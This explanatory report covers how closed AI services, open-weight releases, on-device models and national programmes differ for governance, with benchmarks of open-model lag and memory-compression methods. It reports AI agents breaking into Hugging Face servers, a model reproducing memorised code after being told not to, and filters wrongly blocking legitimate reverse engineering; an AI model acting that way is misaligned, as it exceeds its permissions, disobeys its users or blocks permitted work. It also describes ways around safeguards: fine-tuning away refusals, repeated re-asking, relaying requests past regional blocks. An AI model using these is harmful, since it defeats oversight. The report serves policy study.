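# How open-weight, on-device and national AI models spread capability and complicate governance

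## How AI oversight came to depend on a few providers

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and technical measures that governments and developers use to try to keep AI safe and lawful. Since about 2020, much of it has depended on one commercial arrangement, in which a company trains a capable model, keeps it on servers it controls, and sells access over the internet. Because every request passes through those servers, the company can monitor how people use the model, refuse some requests, and shut the model down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their strongest models this way.

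Three developments now put capable models outside that arrangement. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Phones and personal computers have become powerful enough to run models without a remote service. Governments have begun to build or host their own models.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples to improve the network's output. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars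 to develop.

A trained model's weights hold everything it has learned. Running them to get an answer is called inference. Each answer costs a tiny fraction of what training cost, so anyone who obtains a copy of the weights gets most of the value of the training run without paying for it.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model. For example, a hospital could fine-tune a general model on radiology images. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone else who has the weights can use it to undo that training.

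### From published models to paid access

In 2019 OpenAI built GPT-2, a text generator, in several sizes and at first published the weights of only the smaller ones, reasoning that these would write less convincing fake news. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, judged this a very imprecise form of control, since the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses. Withholding part of a release can also fail because users may be able to replace the missing part. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could do nothing with it as released, but those who found substitute code online got the full chatbot, including its offensive replies.

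When OpenAI began offering GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and sold access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons, with safety last: selling access would pay for research, few organisations could have run such large models anyway, and with a published model, "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". The arrangement regulators now rely on therefore began in good part as a way to earn money. But OpenAI did control how the model was used, by requiring customers to get approval, reviewing every application before launch, and cutting off uses such as spam and harassment.

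Shevlane named the practice structured access and developed a theory of it. Model weights are both information that people can copy and a tool they can use. A provider can let people use the tool without giving them the information. This requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from removing the use controls. Publishing the weights defeats both, because the developer cannot take them back and recipients can pass them on.

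### One request through a closed service

A provider that runs its own model can identify the account behind a request, filter or log the request, ban the user, and patch or withdraw the model. One case from 2026 illustrates most of these powers.

In May of that year, a user asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Singh (2026) described the case in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, drawing on Anthropic's own report on misuse.

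The request reached Anthropic under an account. Accounts let a provider vet customers, limit how many requests each can send, give trusted users more access, and block whole regions. Anthropic restricts access by region, but in this case an intermediary platform had bypassed the restriction by relaying requests through American infrastructure.

A classifier, a separate program that screens text for dangerous content, then blocked the request. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them. Filters can also limit users to less capable models. In another of the five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed, a researcher outside the United States worked with Claude on bird flu for several weeks, exchanging thousands of messages. The classifiers blocked the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, so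 the work went ahead on weaker ones.

Usage records let a provider review past activity. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts that raised some concern, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. In the chikungunya case, it connected the proposal to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. Across the biological cases, it also shared findings with governments and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate.

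Anthropic then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. A change of this kind can reach every user at once because no user holds a copy of the old version. A provider can also withdraw a single capability or a whole model, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026.

None of this kept the intermediary out for good, because its operator returned with new identities and kept buying access through resellers. The platform also sent any prompt Claude rejected to other models with looser safeguards, so Anthropic's filter applied only to its own model. The only public account comes from Anthropic, which withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and the techniques. The company could not "assert that they intended harm", in the words quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Outsiders cannot check whether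 it banned the right people.

### What regulators take from the arrangement

Governments have relied on these powers, usually without saying so. In *Local AI Governance*, an early statement of the problem, Sokhansanj (2025) observed that providers such as OpenAI and Google form "clear points of control" and that the rules of the European Union, the United States and China all assume such a point exists.

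The EU, the United States and China have each directed AI rules at companies they can find. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", for example models that took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train. These developers must evaluate their models, test them against attack, and report to the European AI Office or national authorities. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recounts that a 2023 order by President Biden demanded information about models above 10²⁶ operations, and that President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. China requires some companies that offer AI services to file their algorithms with the government, and requires providers to screen out illegal content.

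An audit is a formal check of whether a system or an organisation meets a standard. Closed services are convenient to audit because the auditor has one company to approach and a known set of models to examine, and the company can allow tests without handing over the weights. Shevlane sketches one method in which an outside researcher sends in an analysis tool, the developer runs it on the private model, and the researcher gets the results. If the audit finds a fault, the company can fix it for all users.

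Only someone who saw an incident can report it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements. Signatories commit to track and document serious incidents and to report them to the AI Office. Anthropic claims that providers like itself will keep gaining a view of threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, but the chikungunya case supports it, since an outside agency had no obvious way to learn of the blocked request except from Anthropic.

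Recalling a closed model is even simpler, because the regulator has to reach only one company, which can shut down access on its own servers. Shevlane compares this kind of regulation to under-age drinking laws, which work by regulating the people who sell the alcohol.

The arrangement also gives private providers a great deal of discretion, and their filters sometimes block legitimate users. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, the main site from which people download open models. When Hugging Face investigated, Claude's safeguards wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Shevlane has two replies to the charge that structured access centralises power. The first is that governments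 can write the rules that providers enforce. The second is that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it, and may even favour those who are already powerful. Handcuffs, for example, are widely available, but that has not spread the power to arrest people. The second reply is stronger, because the first holds only where governments have written such rules, and elsewhere the provider decides alone.

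### Three routes out

Publishing a model's weights is the most direct way for the model to leave its provider's control. The developer of an open-weight model uploads the weights to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, and anyone may then download, run and fine-tune the model. Developers usually keep back the training data, so the label "open source" overstates what they share. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by just over four months, according to a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

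Many people who use an open-weight model still reach it through a company's servers. Amazon and Microsoft offer such models to their cloud customers, as do specialist hosts like Together AI and Fireworks, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A host can monitor and ban its own customers, but a banned customer can switch hosts or download the model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), summarising a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, reports that the original provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" and that organisations running the model themselves may have to supply their own.

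The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after release. A hosting platform can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but copies on other sites and private disks remain. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open-weight models are so hard to monitor after release, the EU's Code steers developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

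An on-device model runs on the user's own phone, computer or vehicle. Some makers ship the weights inside a product without publishing them, as with the filters that alter faces in phone videos. They can try to keep some control by encrypting the weights or requiring a licence key that expires, but Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle", and they still have no direct way to monitor use. In other cases, the user has downloaded an open-weight model to a laptop. Sokhansanj considers this much harder to govern than the same model in a data centre, which takes investment and has a physical presence that inspectors can find. The authorities would have to monitor personal computers to learn how people use models on laptops, which Sokhansanj rejects as impractical and a violation of individual rights.

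Governments start national programmes for a different reason. A ministry that rents a foreign company's model depends on that company's prices, terms of use and survival. Sovereign AI is the policy of keeping models, computing power or data under domestic control, and a government can pursue it by training a model or by hosting one that somebody else trained. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government which holds the weights has the most governable form of AI, because no vendor can take the model away. That is true for the government itself, but outsiders such as auditors and foreign regulators no longer have a company to approach.

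The table sets the three routes beside the closed service. The national column assumes that the state holds the weights.

| | Closed service | Published weights | On-device model | National programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The provider | Anyone who downloads them | The device's owner, sometimes in encrypted form | The government or its contractor |
| Who runs the model? | The provider | Any host or user with enough hardware | The user | A ministry or a domestic operator |
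| Who can see its use? | The provider | Whoever runs each copy | The user, unless the device reports back | The domestic operator |
| Who can update it? | The provider, for everyone at once | The developer can publish a new version; each holder decides whether to adopt it | The maker, if the device accepts updates; otherwise the user | The government or its contractor |
| Who can stop it? | The provider, for one user or for all | Each holder, for that copy only | The user; the maker only through a licence key or a forced update | The government |

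The open-weight, on-device and national categories overlap in real systems. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, needs several servers at full size, but DeepSeek also used its output to train smaller models that run on personal machines. Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates, is an open model that people elsewhere can run. A ministry could also download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on its own files and run it in its own data centre. The ministry could then see, patch or stop that copy. The original developer could not, and a regulator abroad would need the ministry's help.

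Sokhansanj relates that researchers affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army published work on a military language model they had fine-tuned from Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the researchers already had the weights, so Meta could not stop them by banning an account or switching off a server.

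## What an open-weight release hands over and how far it trails closed models

Every open-weight release gives anyone who wants them the same kind of files the military researchers got from Meta. How much this weakens control over AI depends on what people do with the files and how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

### From one upload to many copies

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Because of the model's hacking skills, Z.ai first spent two weeks testing it with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. During those weeks, Z.ai had as much control over the model as any closed provider and could still have cancelled the release. It then published the weights, some 320 billion numbers, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell them as long as they keep the copyright notice.

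Once the weights are released, other people copy them. Some keep the files on their own disks, and others post them on other sites, known as mirrors. Hosting companies sell access to the model by the token, a word fragment that AI companies use to measure text. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, through American hosts as well as through the developers themselves.

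Other people modify the model, most often by quantisation, a form of compression that stores each weight less precisely. Quantising GLM-5.3 from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks it from about 640 gigabytes to about 160, so it runs on much cheaper hardware, with some loss of quality. People also fine-tune the model for their own purposes or merge it with a related one. Each result is a derivative model with its own name and downloads, and people compress and fine-tune the derivatives too.

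Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, in many cases with little effort, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Often, getting past safeguards doesn't even require fine-tuning. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Anthropic found relatively simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

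The developer cannot recall these copies, since it has no list of who holds them and no connection to their machines. It can publish a safer version, but the people it worries about most have no reason to switch. AISI therefore describes the loss of control as permanent and, for models with dangerous capabilities, the resulting risk of misuse as irreversible.

A hosting platform can do a little more. If Hugging Face took down GLM-5.3, software that fetches the model from that address would stop working, and Bengio and colleagues expect that many casual users would give up. Copies elsewhere would survive, including those on the servers of companies that sell access. A platform can find exact duplicates by comparing file fingerprints, but quantising or fine-tuning a model changes its weights and so the fingerprint. To find altered versions, the platform would have to rely on names and on what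 uploaders disclose about a model's origin. Removal would probably achieve most in the first hours, before many people have the files.

AISI lists private hosting and a base that no provider can alter or retire among the benefits of open-weight models, and its own safety researchers use them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models without warning in June 2026, after an American export order. An organisation running its own copy of an open-weight model could not have lost it that way.

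### Who publishes the strongest models

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the field on December 3, 2026. Z.ai's GLM series and DeepSeek's V4-Pro have been its main rivals during the year. Alibaba releases some models openly and keeps others closed. Epoch AI's data list a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as open, while the larger Qwen3-Max and the newer Qwen 3.6 Plus are available only through Alibaba's service.

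The leading American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1. In October, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released models that companies can run on their own servers, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 in November. OpenAI publishes the weights of a weaker model alongside its closed ones. It released gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, and the closed GPT-5 two days later. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150.

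Meta used to be the most important publisher of open-weight models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes its Llama 2, released in 2023, as the first open model to approach the frontier. In July 2024 Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count. But when Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the weights and sold access. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch's index, against just under 152 for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released the same month. It was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. If Meta had published the weights, open models would have been about two months behind that spring, at least on this index. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on which companies choose to publish.

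### What a lag in months measures

Researchers usually measure a model's lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high on some test and taking the time between the two releases. Raschka did this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4. If the lag is counted to the present instead, it grows every day, so the release-day figure is the lowest a model will ever have. By December 3, Kimi's lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed and no open-weight model had done better. Ergo, with 323 points, was 177 days behind.

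Averages smooth out some of this movement. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released about eight months apart. In October 2025, Epoch reported an average lag of three months and a gap of seven points. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, since the confidence interval for a single model is often ten points wide.

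The lag has varied much more over a longer period. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the lag on another Artificial Analysis index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since been as short as 2.2 months. Only 23 of the 324 open models it charts beat every earlier open model.

### Tests of hacking skill

AISI has looked at cyber capability in particular, because the lag gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses with the strongest closed models before models of similar skill become available without safeguards. AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026.

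The first part used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form) or breaking into a website. The easiest were suited to people with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest required at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

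The second part depended less on any single skill. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

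Combining both parts, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long operation.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 separately and also judged its hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6 (CAISI, 2026). It judged the model's overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The table lists the measurements of GLM-5.2.

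| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, charted by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, coding, research and office tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

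The choice of test alone can double the estimated gap between open-weight and closed models, so a single figure means little without the name of the test.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on July 16, 2026, had an even more uneven record. Users of Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes, placed it above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for building web pages, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week after the launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed it far behind on hacking. The assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged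 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target machine, while the strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It took over the whole network in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. The assessment concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence about well-protected networks. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the closed models ran without their outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot switch off, and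 that Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench.

Later tests of GLM-5.3 disagree about how much the gap has narrowed. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed it six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index, while the US standards agency NIST estimated about four months. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own restricted Mythos model, which suggests hardly any gap. But GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 scenarios when the security company Irregular tested it on operations with many linked steps, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment that was not identical.

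One possible explanation is that open models are close behind closed ones on single tasks and further behind on long operations, as GLM-5.2 was in AISI's tests. But Kimi K3 scored poorly on ExploitBench, where every task concerns a single flaw, so the pattern may be specific to Z.ai's models.

Even a model six months behind can do damage. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the corrected code is public for a while before the update reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each, and that the attacks needed one click from the victim. For an attack like this, having a good enough model that runs without a provider watching matters more than whether a better one exists elsewhere.

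### Why the real lag may be longer

Benchmarks can overstate how capable open models are, because developers know which public tests buyers look at and can train their models on exercises that closely resemble them. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests they had chosen, yet they still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the difference between benchmarks and real work.

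A model may also score well because it has memorised the answer. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that when Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws in open-source code, the model relied partly on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. The rules of that test allowed this, but in another test the model reproduced code from memory after the researchers had told it not to. Scores earned this way are a poor guide to how the model would do on a company's private code, which it could not have memorised.

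In November 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that developers cannot train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the added tests put Chinese models slightly further back, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. Stronger American models arrived at about the same time, so the index alone doesn't show how much of that gap is new.

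Nearly all these comparisons also leave out models that closed developers have not yet released. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and the day OpenAI put it on sale. Open-weight models therefore trail the best model in any laboratory by more than the gap between release dates. This makes no difference to most users and attackers, because they cannot get access to unreleased models.

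The measured gap may be too large, however, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Anyone can also keep improving an open-weight model after its release, so its score on release day is the minimum that determined users can get from it.

### Why a short lag may not last

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer finds a new way to make models more useful and moves ahead, then others work out the method and catch up. They compared three such periods. After OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model to reason at length before answering, open models took 8.5 months to catch up. After Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the period of reliable agents, open models took 4.8 months. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each period. Three periods are very few to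 support such a rule, and their firm chose the models and tests itself. Even if the rule holds, the next big advance will widen the gap again until open models catch up.

Closed developers could also gain a lasting advantage from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that these developers may pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback. A developer that publishes its weights gets feedback only from people who use its own service, so it misses much of what other users learn.

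The lag also depends on access to chips and to the output of other companies' models. Chinese developers have rented advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the United States has tightened its rules on such rentals. American companies have also made it harder to distill their models, which means training another model on their output. Many people believe that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of the developers deny it. Tom's Hardware reports that the tighter rental rules and the barriers to distillation could together widen the lag to as much as nine months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days in November does not yet support that forecast.

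### Price and use

Open-weight models are catching up in use partly because they are cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could pay for about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although extra runs help only if the model has some chance of succeeding. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

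The newest open models are not always much cheaper than closed ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost per task of Kimi K3 at $0.94, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 cost about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 cost only $0.32 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.04. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2, and every host has to pay for the hardware to run it.

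Use of open-weight models has grown later than their capability. DeepSeek-R1 alarmed stock market investors in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. By August 2026 the hosting company Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison is rough because the figures are months apart and OpenAI's leaves out ChatGPT.

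Because open models cost so little per token, they can take a large share of the text processed but a much smaller share of the money spent. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic alone had more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Interconnects describes a market in which many people pay for the most intelligent model and switch to a cheaper open one once it can do a given task. By then, closed models can do something more valuable. The newsletter forecast in mid-2026 that open models would gain most in repetitive work, such as routine background processing for businesses. Within the open market, adoption is concentrated in a few models.

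Figures like these come from companies that sell access and can count the tokens that pass through their servers. The figures leave out everyone who downloaded the weights and runs the model privately.

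## Models that run on phones, laptops and private servers

Memory is usually the first limit people reach when they run a downloaded model privately. To generate each token, a computer reads the weights it needs and does arithmetic with them, which is fast only if the weights are in working memory. A phone or laptop has much more storage than working memory, but reading from storage is so slow that the processor would spend most of its time waiting.

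### How much memory a model needs

A model's parameters are its individual weights, and the computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits. Eight bits make a byte, so:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte, so a model with 20 billion parameters needs 10 GB of memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, needs 1.4 TB, the combined memory of about 44 top gaming graphics cards with 32 GB each. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit for flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola at about 4 billion 4-bit parameters. The table shows the memory needed for models of five sizes.

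| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical phone model | 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | Flagship phone |
| Apple's largest phone model | 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | Gaming graphics card |
| Meta's Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | High-end gaming graphics card |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 568 GB | 142 GB | Workstation or server |
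| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | Large server installation |

These are minimum figures. Developers often keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, so the 4-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B takes up 15 GB rather than the 13.5 GB the formula gives. The model also needs memory for data about the text it has processed, which grows with the length of the conversation. On a phone, the operating system and other apps share the same memory. An iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB, so a 10 GB model would leave only 2 GB for everything else.

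A model that fits in a device's memory may still run slowly. A device running a conventional model with 70 billion parameters has to read about 40 GB of weights for every token, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face. Apple's M4 Max laptop chip reads 546 GB per second, so it could produce at most 13 or 14 tokens per second, and in practice it produces 8 to 12.

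### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantisation saves memory by rounding a model's weights so that each takes fewer bits to store. Four bits can represent only 16 values and two bits only four, so the computer replaces each weight with the nearest available value and keeps a scaling factor for each group of weights. The rounding errors make the model less accurate, and engineers have two main ways to reduce this loss.

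One way to fit a large model on a laptop is to round some weights more than others. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek V4 Flash would not fit on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. An independent developer stored most of its weights in about 2 bits and the ones sensitive to rounding in 8. The resulting 80.8 GB file averages about 2.3 bits per weight and fits on the laptop.

The other is quantisation-aware training, in which the developer imitates the rounding during training so that the model learns to work despite it. Apple used this method with 2-bit weights for the 3-billion-parameter phone model described in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). Using 2 bits throughout would shrink such a model from 6 GB to 0.75 GB, although according to the hardware survey Apple did not use 2 bits uniformly. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 for 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onwards, according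 to NVIDIA's page for the model. Kimi K3's 1.4 TB size therefore already includes the reduction that other models get from compression after release, and shrinking it much further would probably reduce its quality more.

Compression can let a model run on devices with less memory. The start-up PrismML has compressed the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 to fit on an iPhone 17 Pro, according to MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026), which cites a report in The Information. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would need more memory than the phone has, so PrismML must have used fewer bits. Fitting the model on the phone does not show that it kept the original's abilities.

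### Training small models on large ones

Distillation produces a model that is small from the start. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model distilled from its closed model Muse Spark 1.2. *Agents Leave the Cloud* explains that Meta trained Glimmer to reproduce the probabilities Muse Spark assigned to every possible next token. This teaches the small model more than finished text would, because the probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible and how likely each one was. Meta then trained Glimmer further on long documents and tool-use tasks.

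Compressed to 4 bits per weight, Glimmer takes up less than 20 GB, and Meta reports that the compression reduces accuracy by less than 1%. A second, much smaller network predicts several tokens at a time for Glimmer to check together, which raises its speed to 233 tokens per second on an Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card. According to Meta's page for the model, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), Glimmer can carry out multi-step tasks without a network connection.

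In Meta's tests, Glimmer beat Qwen3.6 27B at using tools, scoring 75.5 against 62.5 on one benchmark, but lost to it at operating a computer, scoring 65.9 against 75.6. Meta chose the tests and the competitors, and *Agents Leave the Cloud* describes an independent assessment by Artificial Analysis as less favourable. Even so, Glimmer shows that a company can keep its best model closed and still pass on some of that model's ability to one that runs on a home computer.

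### Using part of a model at a time

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their weights into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. This design greatly reduces the arithmetic and the number of weights read for each token. It does not by itself save memory, because the next token may use different experts and the computer needs quick access to all of them.

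Apple changed how often the model chooses. Its largest phone model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters and keeps the whole set in the phone's flash storage. Apple explains that flash is too slow to fetch new experts for every token, so the model chooses them once for each request:

1. A small part of the model reads the request and selects a set of experts.
2. The phone copies the selected experts from storage into working memory.
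3. It combines them with shared weights that are active for every request, forming a smaller model.
4. That smaller model writes the answer and reselects its experts only from time to time.

Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active, depending on the task. If Apple stores them at 4 bits, they occupy 0.5 to 2 GB of working memory instead of 10 GB.

Apple's graders preferred the new model's dictation in 44.7% of comparisons and the old system's in 17.6%. They scored its speech at 4.15 out of 5, up from 3.87. Only 1 billion parameters were active in both tests, so the results show that the design suits voice features but are weak evidence of how it handles harder tasks. Simon (2026) concluded in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that the design saves memory and battery life on a Mac but does not improve the model's mathematics.

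Outside developers are using similar methods with models they did not train. *Paging the Experts* (2026) describes a system that runs a public mixture-of-experts model from an iPhone's storage. In *AI On Your Gaming PC* (2026), Hackaday tried Strata, a free program that runs a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model on a gaming PC whose graphics card has 12 GB of memory. Strata keeps the most frequently used experts on the card, all of them in ordinary memory and a 29 GB lookup table on disk. Its developer reports 50 to 90 tokens per second. Hackaday found that the model was good at spotting faulty code but made mistakes about who founded Hackaday.

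Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, described a program that runs a model about the size of Kimi K3 with 25 GB of working memory. Nearly all of the weights have to stay in storage, and the model runs slowly. The program shows that a model of that size can run on a home computer with a large disk, but not that it would be very useful for long tasks.

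### How far consumer hardware trails the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that anyone with one top gaming graphics card, then priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, for example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model released in July 2025 scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI's o1, released nearly eight months earlier, had scored 52. By July 2025 the best model scored 68.

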